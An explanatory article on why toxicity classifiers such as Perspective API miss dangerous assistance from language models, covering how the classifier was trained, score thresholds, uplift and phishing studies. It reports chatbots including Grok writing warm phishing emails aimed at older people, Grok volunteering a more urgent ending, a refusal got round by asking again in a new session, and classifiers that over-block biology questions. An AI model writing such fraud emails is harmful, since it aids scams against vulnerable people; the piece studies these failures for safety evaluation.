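# Why low toxicity scores coexist with dangerous assistance from language models

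## Toxicity scores and aligned language models

A toxicity score is a software-generated number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely people are to find a text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. Website operators first used these scores to moderate reader comments, and researchers later applied them to language models. A model whose answers score low can still be dangerous, because it can politely help someone commit fraud, write malware or build a weapon.

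Reporters at Reuters (2025), for example, asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, for an email to deceive elderly people, and Grok wrote one in the name of a charity that does not exist. The email is warm and polite throughout. The supposed charity professes respect for old people, offers them care and company, and invites them to follow a link. Grok warned against using the email in real life, then suggested a more urgent ending without being asked.

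Emails of this kind work on some people. Reuters and Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher who studies phishing (messages that trick people into revealing sensitive information), sent nine chatbot-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% of the volunteers clicked. This figure probably somewhat overstates how well chatbot-written phishing emails work, since the reporters picked the nine most promising out of several dozen.

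Reuters gave no toxicity score for the charity email, but a separate experiment suggests that it would have been low. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues had an OpenAI model write 500 conversations, half typical of tax scams and half typical of online-shopping scams. Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, flagged none of them.

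### Language models and further training

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting it until it predicts well which word or fragment of a word comes next. To write, the model makes this prediction, adds a likely candidate to the text and repeats. After this first stage of training, the model has no particular tendency to be helpful. If a user types a question, the model may continue with an answer, but it may also continue with more questions or an abusive reply, because its training text contained plenty of both.

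Developers therefore train the model further. Gressel and colleagues describe the goal as a model that follows instructions, keeps up a persona and avoids unsafe responses. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. The developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the language model so that the second model rates its answers higher. An aligned model is a language model that has been trained further, usually on human preferences, to be helpful and to avoid harmful output. The term "aligned" describes what the developers were trying to do, whether or not they succeeded. Grok had been through training of this sort when it wrote the charity email.

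Such failures occur partly because helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Several people in the industry told Reuters that companies fear losing users to a more permissive competitor if their models decline too many requests. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that the company with the least restrictive policies has an advantage in attracting traffic.

The models are also inconsistent. When a reporter asked Grok for an email that would persuade old people to hand over their life savings, it refused and called the idea unethical and illegal. A few minutes later, in a new session, the same request produced an email that asked for the recipient's bank details and Social Security number. Chatbots usually choose among likely words partly at random, so the same request can produce quite different answers. A single answer is therefore poor evidence of how a model behaves. Measuring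 how often it goes wrong requires collecting and judging many answers to many different requests.

### Classifiers and thresholds

Developers wanted an automatic score because judging the answers by hand takes a long time. At ten seconds each, a million answers would take one person about 2,800 hours, well over a year of full-time work, and the developer would need to repeat the work after each substantial change to the model.

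A classifier can supply toxicity scores. It is a program that learns from examples people have labelled, such as comments marked "toxic" or "not toxic", and sorts new items into the same categories. Many classifiers give a number first, and somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which a text counts as toxic. In Google's *Get started with Perspective API*, a tutorial for programmers, a sample comment receives 0.9 out of 1.0. The Coral Project, which makes comment software for news sites, set its default threshold at 0.8. At that setting, its software would reject the tutorial's comment but let through another that scored 0.79. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also blocks more harmless comments.

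The choice of threshold matters just as much in research. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that researchers commonly picked thresholds such as 0.7 ad hoc and often did not state them. A claim that "2% of this model's answers are toxic" is hard to interpret without the threshold, since the same answers might yield 1% or 5% at a different one.

Chatbots also use classifiers as filters. Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, described the usual arrangement to Reuters. Filters examine the user's request before it reaches the model. The model, which has itself been trained when to decline, then responds, and more filters check the response before the user sees it. Each filter detects only what its makers trained it to detect, such as fraud or bad language. A free, fast classifier for bad language was already available when researchers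 began measuring harmful output from language models on a large scale.

### Perspective API

That classifier was Perspective API. An API (application programming interface) lets one piece of software use another, so a newspaper's comment system can send Perspective a comment and get a score back. Jigsaw launched the service in 2017 to combat online harassment, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google*, and it grew out of a collaboration with Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia. In June 2017, the *New York Times* announced that the tool would let it open most of its articles to comments by the end of the year, according to OODA Loop. By February 2021, the service was handling 500 million requests a day (Jigsaw, 2021).

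Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone ...". The uses Jigsaw had in mind all involve one person writing something that may drive another away. Publishers could warn commenters about their own wording, moderators could find abusive comments faster, and readers could hide them. A chatbot's reply to a would-be fraudster is different because the reader asked for it and is probably pleased to have it.

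Perspective has six main attributes, each with its own score:

- toxicity, the general score and by far the most used;
- severe toxicity, for the more hateful and aggressive cases;
- identity attack, for hostility toward people because of, for example, their religion or ethnicity;
- insult;
- profanity;
- threat, for text that expresses an intention to hurt someone.

Jigsaw's own list also includes a score for sexually explicit text. Useful instructions for violence need not threaten anybody, so they can fall outside the threat score, which may look the closest of the six to a measure of danger. No score on the list covers fraud, malware or weapons.

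The survey by Hartmann and colleagues shows how far research came to depend on this one tool. They searched three academic databases, obtained the full text of 397 candidate papers and kept 229. Following citations added another 12, for a total of 241 papers that use or study Perspective. In 83 of these, researchers used it as a baseline for comparison with detectors of abusive language that they had built or were testing. Another 50 papers used it to study online discourse, for example to measure how uncivil political discussion on Twitter had become. In 29 papers, developers used it to filter training data, deleting the passages it flagged before training a language model. Another 61 used it to evaluate language models, mostly by scoring their output. The remaining 18 were critiques of the tool.

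The total is probably an undercount, because the surveyors could not obtain 57 papers that had passed their first screening. The categories are less certain than the total. One author assigned the labels by hand, mostly from short extracts. A language model repeated the labelling as a check, and its labels matched the author's on the type of use in 80.3% of cases. The authors re-examined the disagreements and changed only three labels. They also argue that researchers should own and govern their measuring instruments, but the counts do not depend on that argument.

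The 29 papers on filtering and the 61 on evaluation, together over a third of the total, matter most for the study of language models. They show that researchers used the same classifier to help select a model's training text and, later, to evaluate the finished model. The classifier was built to moderate comments, and in 2017 its designers did not have this use in mind.

Convenience explains much of Perspective's popularity. It was free, while some commercial competitors charged for each item. It accepted short texts in 18 languages without any preparation and replied in about 100 milliseconds, so a researcher could score a million answers in a little over a day, even submitting them one at a time. It also had Google's name behind it, and Jigsaw published more documentation than most companies do for such services. Researchers then built Perspective into RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used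 test of how readily models produce toxic text, and HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a suite for comparing many models on the same tasks. Anyone who wanted results comparable with earlier ones had to use the same classifier. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that Perspective became the de facto standard because it was already the common reference point, not necessarily because it was the most valid or best-performing tool.

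In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw has committed to keeping Perspective, the standard tool for scoring toxicity, running until 31 December 2026, but it offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. Jigsaw explains that AI capabilities have evolved and that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. After that date, nobody will be able to score a new model's answers with Perspective or check an old result by scoring the same text again. To preserve some scores for later study, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through Perspective between May and August 2026 and released the scores for 5.9 million pieces of text. The archive will help researchers interpret past work, but it doesn't include scores for any other text.

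### Incivility, prohibited content and uplift

Some papers in the survey set out to study the safety of language models and then measured toxicity, without mentioning any gap between the two. This can happen because a claim that a model is safe may be about incivility, prohibited content or uplift. Incivility is rude, insulting or demeaning expression. Prohibited content is text that breaks a written safety policy, whether or not it is useful to anyone. Uplift is how much the model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the other resources that person already has.

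A chatbot-written scam email, such as a friendly appeal from a fake charity, can contain no incivility and still break the rules of at least some of the companies whose chatbots write such emails. Anthropic, whose model Claude wrote one of the five emails that drew clicks, told Reuters that its usage policy forbids using Claude to generate phishing scams. Google said that the phishing emails Reuters had obtained from its chatbot Gemini violated its policies, and it retrained the chatbot.

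The 11% click rate does not show whether the emails gave anyone uplift, because all nine came from chatbots and there was no human-written email to compare them with. In an earlier study of university students, Heiding did make that comparison and found that phishing emails from ChatGPT could be just as effective as those written by people. On that evidence, a swindler who already writes well gains little from any single email. He may still save a good deal of time and money, because a chatbot can produce many variations at almost no cost. A swindler who writes badly, or who does not know the victim's language, may gain more. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's investigators look for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation, and ask how much more harm was done with AI than would have been done without it. That comparison requires evidence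 of what people manage to do, which a score computed from an email's wording cannot provide.

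## How a toxicity classifier scores a text

Perspective's first toxicity model scored a text by its similarity to comments that people had called toxic, according to Conversation AI, the Jigsaw research group behind the tool.

Two dangerous texts would probably get low Perspective scores in that comparison. One is the charity email that Grok wrote for Reuters. The other is a hypothetical laboratory procedure for making a poison, which a chatbot has written in numbered steps and in the flat tone of a chemistry manual. Nobody seems to have published a score for either, so this expectation rests on how Jigsaw collected comments, had them labelled and trained Perspective on the labels.

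### The training comments

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces Perspective to a meeting between Conversation AI and women targeted by Gamergate, a harassment campaign in the video-game world. The women described relentless attempts to silence them, and Conversation AI set out to detect the language that drives people out of conversations. To do that, it needed examples of people talking to one another.

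Some of the comments came from Wikipedia, where each article has a talk page for editors to discuss changes and sometimes quarrel. According to *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), Perspective was trained on Wikipedia's moderation decisions about abuse and on samples from other online communities. News sites also supplied comments. The *New York Times* shared 16 million moderated comments going back to 2007, but Jigsaw used these for a second set of attributes, separate from the main toxicity score.

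Jigsaw could later train on text that Perspective's clients had submitted for scoring. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, trained a network on 38 million records drawn from this text, most of them in English. The developers translated the text into further languages, and human annotators labelled the records for toxicity. The collection may have included a few scam emails and chemistry procedures. These were probably rare, since the service existed to moderate comments, and the annotators would have judged them by how polite the wording was.

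Encyclopedia prose, by contrast, was added to the training data deliberately. Early models had learned that words for often-attacked groups appear mostly in attacks. In a conference presentation, Jigsaw showed that a naively trained model gave a toxicity score of 0.82 to a sentence announcing the start of a gay and lesbian film festival. To correct the imbalance, the developers took passages from Wikipedia articles, assumed they were non-toxic, and added 4,620 of them to a dataset of 127,820 examples.

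This was a sensible remedy for the film festival example, but it also added impersonal explanations of how things work, the labelled text most like a technical manual, to the training data as examples of harmless writing. The passages made up less than 4% of the total, and the developers added them to balance the names of groups, so any effect on the poison procedure would be to lower its score, perhaps only slightly.

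### The question put to annotators

Jigsaw publicly defines toxicity as rude or unreasonable wording that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), a study of how raters' identities affect their labels, uses the same two-part definition. Annotators worked from a looser scheme. As Hartmann and colleagues read it, the scheme joins the two parts with "or", so an annotator could mark a comment as toxic for either one alone.

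Even the looser version hardly applies to the charity email, which is courteous and gives a lonely reader no obvious reason to break off the exchange. The poison procedure isn't addressed to anyone, so it can't be rude to a reader. An annotator who recognised the fraud or the poison might still have marked the text as toxic, because "unreasonable" is vague and some people will interpret it broadly. Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were, so outsiders can't check how often this happened.

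Before their main survey, Kumar and colleagues asked crowd workers, who are paid online for small tasks, what they look for when deciding whether a comment is "toxic". Of the 79 usable answers, about 60% mentioned insulting or demeaning language and a third mentioned attacks on someone's identity. Profanity came up in 19% and threats or intimidation in 16%. Around a tenth mentioned comments that were off-topic or not constructive, and about a fifth fitted none of these themes. Some of that fifth may have had crime in mind, but too few to make it a separate theme.

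The researchers tried to keep crime out of the question. They avoided the word "abusive" because it might suggest cybercrime for profit, or unsafe material about drugs and self-harm. They also treated phishing as a different kind of classification problem, one that expert raters can settle, whereas toxicity depends on the reader. An expert can establish that the charity named in a phishing email does not exist, but an annotator who sees only the email and has to say whether it is toxic has no reason to look the charity up.

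### Turning labels into a score

Several people judge each comment, and they often disagree. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that 3 to 10 raters, from a pool of almost 9,000, saw each comment in one large set that Jigsaw released. The model learns to predict the share of raters who call a comment toxic. If seven out of ten say yes, the target is 0.7.

During training, the developers compare the model's output with the target and adjust the model to reduce the error. Lees and colleagues used a standard error measure called cross-entropy. If *y* is the target and *p* is the model's output, the error on one comment is

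−*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*).

For any given target *y*, this loss is smallest when *p* equals *y*, so a model that had learned perfectly would output 0.7 for a comment that seven out of ten raters called toxic. A toxicity score therefore predicts the share of raters who would call a text toxic. If nine raters in ten would find a scam email civil, its correct score is 0.1.

The network that produces the forecast is a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots. Most earlier models split a text into entries from a fixed vocabulary, which makes them brittle when commenters misspell words or mix languages. The network of Lees and colleagues reads bytes instead, the small units in which computers store text. An ordinary English letter takes up one byte. The network then works as follows:

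1. It converts each byte into a list of numbers.
2. At every position, it scores blocks of one, two, three and four bytes for how useful they are, and takes an average of the blocks weighted by those scores. In this way it learns which groups of letters matter.
3. It merges neighbouring positions, which halves the length of the sequence and saves time.
4. It passes the result through a stack of layers, 24 in the smaller version. Each layer adjusts every position in light of the others, so that "you are not stupid" need not look the same as "you are stupid".
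5. It produces one number for each attribute and squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1.

The attributes share every step except this last one. Their scores need not add up to 1, so a comment can score high on both insult and profanity.

The network first learned to fill in gaps in ordinary, unlabelled text. Half of this text came from 4.6 billion comments and messages, and half came from a large multilingual collection of web documents. It probably included plenty of technical prose, so the network may have become quite good at predicting how a chemistry manual continues. But nobody had marked which passages could help someone hurt people, and the labels used in later training covered only toxicity.

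So the limitation comes mainly from the labels. When Lees and colleagues trained the larger version further on messages that use emojis hatefully, it classified 90.8% of a test set correctly. A similar network could presumably learn to detect some kinds of dangerous text if people labelled enough examples for danger.

The classifier predicts annotators' verdicts on comments very well. Lees and colleagues measured its performance with AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the English version of Perspective then in service reached 0.974. The test comments came from the same traffic and the same kind of annotation as the training data, so this result doesn't measure how the classifier ranks laboratory procedures.

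Jigsaw launched the new network on 9 December 2021 for ten new languages and kept English and some other languages on the earlier models for the time being. English scores in studies from before that date therefore came from a different network, which Jigsaw had trained for the same purpose.

Jigsaw also retrained its models without giving users a version number to cite. Hartmann and colleagues report that when another team ran RealToxicityPrompts, the standard set of test prompts, through a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The number of prompts that counted as toxic fell by 49%, although the prompts themselves had not changed.

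### What a score of 0.9 means

Finally, the user chooses a threshold. A website can publish any text that scores below it without human review, so its operators need to know what a given score means, which is easy to misinterpret.

According to Jigsaw's technical documentation, as Hartmann and colleagues report it, Perspective adjusts its scores to fit a collection in which exactly half of the texts are toxic. Real collections are rarely so balanced. The comment from Google's tutorial scored 0.9. If the adjustment works perfectly, nine out of ten texts with that score in the balanced collection are toxic. Because half of the collection is toxic, the score is nine times as common among toxic texts as among non-toxic ones.

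Suppose a comment gets the same score, 0.9, in a forum where only 2% of comments are toxic. Out of 1,000 comments, 20 are toxic and 980 are not. Weighting the toxic ones by nine gives 180 against 980, so even though the score is the same, the chance that this comment is toxic is 180/1,160, or about 16%.

Hartmann and colleagues add that the scores are not calibrated to any real-world quantity, such as how common or severe toxicity is. Reading 0.9 as "90% likely to be toxic" may therefore be far off, especially for a well-behaved chatbot's answers, which are rarely toxic. Calibrating the scores would matter much less for the email and the procedure. It would change the scores but ordinarily keep the texts in the same order, so a text ranked among the least toxic would stay there.

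### The missing request

Perspective scores a text without information about who wrote it, who will read it or what came before. Hartmann and colleagues object that much of what makes a remark toxic depends on this context, since friends can exchange words that would be abuse between strangers. The missing context matters even more for a chatbot's answers. "Yes, that amount would be enough" is helpful in reply to a question about flour and dangerous in reply to a question about poison. If a researcher submits only the answer, Perspective gives it the same score in both cases.

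The full laboratory procedure is easier to interpret on its own, and a chemist could probably tell what it is for, but the request may still hold the decisive detail. A student, a safety inspector and a poisoner might all get much the same paragraph about how a toxic substance forms, even though they asked different questions for different reasons.

### The first 501 characters

A classifier may also score only the start of a long answer. In *Hacker's Paradise*, Talas and Hutchings studied how well Perspective detects toxicity in song lyrics that members had posted on Hack Forums, a large cybercrime forum. Two annotators checked 120 low-scoring posts for toxicity that the classifier had missed. Talas and Hutchings concluded that Perspective worked to an extent but was not particularly reliable. When they looked into why, they found that it accepted requests of up to 20 kilobytes, many pages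 of text, but processed only the first 501 characters. They reported this to Google as a bug.

In English, 501 characters is about 80 or 90 words. The forum posts with lyrics averaged 184 words, so the classifier would have missed about half of a typical one. A chatbot's explanation of a laboratory procedure may well begin with 80 words of introduction and safety notice. If a researcher submits such an answer in one piece, the score will reflect that opening and not the procedure.

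In 2026, Hartmann and colleagues still listed the limit among Perspective's flaws and noted that the published documentation does not mention it, so researchers who scored long answers may not have known about it. Those who scored short passages or split long ones would not have been affected. The limit makes little difference to the argument about tone, because the remaining steps of the procedure are as dry as the first ones.

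### Threats and the means to carry them out

A recipe for poison does not meet the definition of the threat attribute because it contains no statement of intent to hurt anyone. It might specify how long to heat a mixture without mentioning a victim.

Comments that people label as threats tend to express hostility rather than offer help with causing harm. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, participants applied the label to a comment that told political opponents to jump off a bridge. The comment is threatening because it is hostile, though it gives no practical help. These participants did not label data for Perspective, and Jigsaw defines each attribute in only a sentence, so the survey is only an approximate guide to Perspective's labels. Still, a classifier trained on such labels learns to recognise how people sound when they wish someone harm.

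The lyrics on Hack Forums show that violent language can also appear without dangerous assistance. Many came from rap battles, in which members boasted about murdering their opponents. The verses express explicit violent intent but contain nothing that would help anyone carry it out. To find posts about actual crime, Talas and Hutchings used a different classifier, which other researchers had built to recognise nine types of cybercrime, including malware and identity theft. They needed both classifiers because each was designed to detect something different.

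### Errors on ordinary comments

Perspective also makes errors in detecting toxicity itself. Some of these resemble its failure to flag dangerous help, but they are a separate problem.

Friendly swearing produces false alarms. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, cite an earlier test in which an older version of Perspective gave the sentence "You are great" a score of 0.03, but 0.82 with a swear word added for emphasis. The problem persisted in their own tests. Their test set, SASS (Selected Adversarial SemanticS), includes 18 harmless sentences with swear words, such as delighted reactions to good news, and Perspective rated all 18 as toxic.

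Ordinary readers are less likely to call a comment toxic than Perspective's scores suggest. Kumar and colleagues showed comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan to 17,280 people. When Perspective put the likelihood that a comment was toxic at 90%, only half of the participants agreed that it was. The participants also disagreed with each other to some degree on 85% of the comments.

The opposite error is scoring implicit toxicity, which is hostility or disrespect without rude words, too low. In the best-known example from SASS, a speaker tells a woman that she looks good in her dress and would probably look even better without it. Perspective gave this remark 22.9%, while the human raters gave it 85.0%. Across the sexual harassment category, Perspective averaged 21.9% and the human raters 80%.

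The table gives some of the individual scores that Piedras and colleagues report, converted to the scale from 0 to 1.

| Remark | Perspective's toxicity score | Judgement of the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| "You are great" (older version) | 0.03 | harmless |
| The same, with a swear word (older version) | 0.82 | harmless |
| Amazement at a surfer, with the word "freaking" | 0.67 | harmless |
| Somebody's hair almost touches the ground | 0.17 | harmless |
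| A woman would look better without her dress | 0.23 | toxic (0.85) |
| A secret is safe as long as the listener obeys | 0.12 | toxic |

The last two rows need caution because the researchers wrote the 250 sentences in SASS, 25 in each of ten categories, to expose weaknesses. For 15 of the sentences in each category, they checked the Perspective score beforehand and kept only sentences that scored below 0.5. The human scores are averages of the three researchers' own ratings. It is therefore unsurprising that Perspective flagged only 5% of the sentences they considered toxic, and this figure does not measure how often the tool fails on a real website. SASS does show that Perspective can miss toxic sentences and that such sentences are easy to write. The researchers did not test the blackmail sentence in the last row beforehand, and it still scored lower than the remark about long hair.

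A separate result suggests that this weakness is hard to remove. Lees and colleagues trained their new network further on a collection of covertly toxic remarks, such as small slights that avoid offensive words. The network's best AUC-ROC was 0.607, not far above guessing. One of the five other models in the comparison matched that score, and the other four scored 0.604 or lower, even though some were specialised for the task.

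### Implicit toxicity and dangerous assistance

The charity email causes harm in a different way from implicit toxicity, although both put something nasty in polite words. The remark about the dress demeans the woman who hears it. She can recognise it as an insult, and so can an annotator who imagines being in her place. Perspective's score of 22.9% for the remark is therefore an error in the task Jigsaw designed the classifier to do.

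Better labels could, in principle, improve that answer. Piedras and colleagues suspect that combining many raters' votes hides the judgments of the minority who notice such things. Kumar and colleagues found that the choice of raters matters. All else being equal, the odds that a participant called a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ people as for others, and 1.48 times as high for people who had themselves been targets of toxic comments. If a developer recruited more raters from these groups, a classifier trained on the resulting labels would probably flag more of the remarks in SASS.

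Dangerous assistance need not insult anybody. The pensioner who receives the fraudulent charity email may be pleased with it until they lose their money, and even annotators who are good at spotting slights would find none in the poison procedure. A low toxicity score for these texts can therefore be correct.

The blackmail sentence can belong to both categories. It threatens the person who hears it, so a good toxicity classifier should flag it. It would also be dangerous assistance if a chatbot wrote it at a blackmailer's request. In such cases, a classifier may catch the dangerous text because it is also abusive, but the email and the procedure contain no abusive language to detect.

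### Perspective and open classifiers

Researchers who want to replace Perspective often use Detoxify, a free, downloadable classifier. Hartmann and colleagues call it the most widely used open alternative. Its makers trained it on labelled comments from three public competitions that Jigsaw organised, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

Detoxify would have most of the problems described so far. Its training comments were written for discussions, not laboratories, and annotators labelled them for toxicity. Like most classifiers of its period, it scores a text without the surrounding conversation. According to its documentation, it rates profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". The labels are also uneven. Pachinger, Planitzer and colleagues (2025) collected new annotations for 1,983 posts from one of the competitions and found that about five annotations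 per post are enough to begin distinguishing real disagreement from mistakes.

Other facts apply only to Perspective. Talas and Hutchings found the 501-character limit there, and Jigsaw's documentation describes the adjustment to an even split for Perspective's scores. A threshold of 0.7 may therefore mean different things in Perspective and Detoxify, so a researcher who switches between them should choose the threshold again. Unannounced retraining is also a problem only with Perspective. A researcher who keeps a copy of Detoxify can run the same version years later and get the same scores, though they will still predict how rude people find a comment.

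## What dangerous assistance is and how uplift is measured

Dangerous assistance is an answer or action by a language model that helps someone carry out serious harm, whatever its tone. A toxicity classifier can score an answer from its text alone, but judging whether the answer is dangerous also requires considering who asked for it and what that person can do with it.

The word "helps" in this definition is hard to apply. A poisoner who gets a laboratory procedure from a chatbot might have found it in a library anyway, or might lack the skill to follow it. In either case, the chatbot's answer is alarming but doesn't change what happens. Researchers and AI companies therefore try to measure uplift, which takes the poisoner's other resources into account.

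### A difference between two probabilities

For a given person and task, uplift is

*P*(success with existing resources and the model) − *P*(success with existing resources alone),

where *P* stands for probability. Existing resources include the person's knowledge, equipment, books, helpers and search engine. Success needs a definition too, such as finishing a procedure within eight weeks. If somebody has a 10% chance of completing a task with a search engine and a 25% chance with a search engine and a chatbot, the uplift is 15 percentage points. It can also be negative, since a chatbot may send its user down a dead end that a textbook would have avoided.

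Some researchers divide the two probabilities instead of subtracting them, which gives a ratio of 2.5 in this example. Ratios make it easier to combine tasks of different difficulty, but they omit the starting probability. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 40% to 80% both double the chance of success, but the second adds forty times as many successes.

Nobody can measure both probabilities in one beginner, because a person who has attempted the task once is no longer a beginner. Researchers can instead run a randomised trial, in which they randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare how often each group succeeds. The result is an average and may not apply to any particular person.

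### One text, several users

Suppose a chatbot writes a correct and complete procedure for making a poison, and three people receive it. (The numbers here are invented.) A professional chemist would succeed 95% of the time with or without it. Someone who has never worked in a laboratory has almost no chance either way, because they can't carry out the steps. A chemistry student's chance of success might rise from 20% to 50%. The text gives the student an uplift of 30 percentage points and the other two almost none, but its toxicity score is the same in all three cases.

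Real experts may gain more than this example suggests. The evidence comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published report on the abilities and risks of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model. Anthropic had scientists use a version of Mythos 5 without its safeguards against harmful answers, and found that users with more expertise got more out of it. The model made arithmetic errors, cited sources that do not exist and presented invented quantities as confidently as real ones. Experts may have gained more partly because they could catch these mistakes. For example, a chemist can recalculate a suspicious number that a beginner may not think to question.

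An answer gives uplift only if it is correct, complete enough to act on and usable by the person reading it. It must also add something to what a search engine already provides. If a website publishes the same poison procedure as a chatbot, the chatbot's answer will then give less uplift, even though its wording has not changed.

### Prohibited content, capability and refusal

Measuring uplift takes far more resources than checking whether an answer breaks a written policy, whether the model refused, or how well the model does on an exam. These checks are useful, but their results don't always match uplift, even in ordinary cases.

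A chatbot can break the policy by giving somebody a recipe instead of refusing, but if the recipe is wrong, the uplift is zero or negative. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, saw something similar when they gave laboratory novices access to chatbots with the safety classifiers switched off. In one task, the novices had to choose DNA fragments and reagents from a long inventory, and the chatbots often recommended the wrong ones. Novices with chatbots submitted their first requests for materials sooner than novices who had only the internet, but they asked for the right materials about as often.

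Automatic judges can label a reply unsafe even when it has no content. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small language models on multiple-choice school science questions. One of these models answered most harmful requests with a single character. A guard model, which judges whether text breaks a written safety policy, still labelled many of these replies unsafe. The researchers concluded that the guard model had classified a lack of capability as a lack of safety.

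Capability is what a model can do in a test, and high capability doesn't guarantee uplift. Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on a set of virology questions that include images, while the human experts who took it averaged 0.221. That is a good reason to investigate uplift, but a person who wants to misuse the model still has to know what to ask, recognise a bad answer and do the physical work.

A correct textbook fact poses the opposite problem to the wrong recipe, because a policy may prohibit the whole topic even though anyone could look the fact up. Anthropic released Fable 5 with classifiers meant to catch requests about biology, and admitted that it had put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. About two months later, the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It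 kept blocking work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Since Anthropic reopened the other topics, it probably didn't think that answering most of the blocked requests would provide serious uplift.

A model can give uplift using only published facts if it is good at finding the relevant ones, choosing among them and fitting them together, since this work takes time and judgement. Some of Anthropic's reviewers credited Mythos 5 with combining knowledge into designs that few people could provide on demand, even though it stayed within the published literature.

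Some dangerous help also looks harmless. While planning their mock scam, the Reuters reporters asked chatbots for the best time of day to send the emails. Anyone who runs a newsletter might ask the same question, and few policies would forbid an answer, but the answer still contributes to the fraud. An evaluator who judges one answer at a time will miss this sort of help because the uplift comes from the whole plan. Anthropic says it therefore studies whether a model can assist people through the long series of tasks that a chemical or biological attack would require.

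Refusal reduces uplift only if the person cannot easily get the same help elsewhere. If one chatbot refuses to write a swindler's email and a more permissive one writes it, the refusal makes almost no difference. Refusing the newsletter editor would not improve safety either, and it would annoy a customer.

### Weapons, malware and fraud

The help a chatbot gives with weapons is mainly technical explanation and troubleshooting, written in the language of manuals and laboratory notebooks. The chemical-weapons specialists who tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic rated its help at or near specialist level in a few areas, including following standard procedures and correcting known failures.

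Weapons projects also involve many steps, which makes uplift sensitive to the step most likely to fail. Suppose a project has ten independent steps and an attacker has an 80% chance of succeeding at each. The chance of completing all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. A model that raises the chance at every step to 90% brings the total to about 35%, an uplift of 24 percentage points.

If one of the ten steps requires practised manual skill, and the attacker's chance of completing it is 5% with or without the model, the model raises the chance of completing all ten steps from 0.7% to 1.9%. The ratio is still almost three, but the uplift is little more than one percentage point, even though the model gives the same excellent advice on the other nine steps as in the previous example. Evidence about advice alone can therefore greatly overstate the uplift for a project with a difficult physical step.

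Malware takes fewer physical steps than a laboratory procedure, and someone may be able to use code without understanding it, so a correct answer can lead to harm more directly. Code also has no tone. Deleting a swear word from a comment in the code would lower the toxicity score, but the program would be just as dangerous because computers ignore comments.

The resources already available to someone writing malware include older chatbots. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a cybersecurity request in one of Anthropic's apps, they pass it to an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. As a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such work, although the underlying model scores far higher without those safeguards. A criminal who already has access to Opus 4.8 should therefore gain little help with malware from Fable 5, as long as the classifiers work.

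In fraud, courtesy helps cause the harm. The charity email that Grok wrote expresses respect for older people to win their trust. An insulting version would get a higher toxicity score and probably fewer clicks. If a developer trained a chatbot to be warmer and more tactful, and changed nothing else, its scam emails might well become more effective.

### Phishing experiments

Fraud is relatively easy to study because researchers can send a message and count the clicks. Reuters and Heiding recruited older volunteers for their 2025 test through a large seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in the north, according to International Finance, a business magazine. The volunteers had agreed to receive several emails, which may have affected how carefully they read them. The test also had no human-written emails for comparison, so it could not measure uplift.

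Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, did include comparison groups. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular person. The researchers built a tool that searches for traces of each target online, compiles a profile and has a language model write an email to match. They divided 101 participants among four kinds of email:

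| Email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary phishing email (control) | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by the automated tool | 54% |
| Written by the tool with human involvement | 56% |

The same emails from the automated tool give the swindler different amounts of uplift depending on what he would otherwise have done. If he would have sent arbitrary phishing emails, the uplift is 54 − 12 = 42 percentage points per email. If he can already write as well as the human experts, it is 54 − 54 = 0.

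The 42-point difference combines the effect of the model's writing with the effect of the background research, because the control emails were not tailored to their recipients. To get the same result, an ordinary swindler would also need a tool like the one the researchers built. Heiding's *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), the journal version of the study, has the same click rates.

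The measured difference of zero is uncertain because the groups were small. If the researchers divided the participants about evenly, each group had around 25 people, and the margin of error on a difference between two such groups is roughly 28 points in either direction. The automated emails may therefore have been much better or worse than those of the human experts. A click is also only the first step in a fraud, and the experiment does not show how many recipients would have handed over money.

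A model can greatly help a phishing campaign even if the attacker could write any one of the emails just as well without it. *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, a 2023 study of phishing with GPT-4, argues that language models make tailored emails only slightly more expensive to produce than generic ones. An attacker who would have sent generic emails can then afford to tailor them all.

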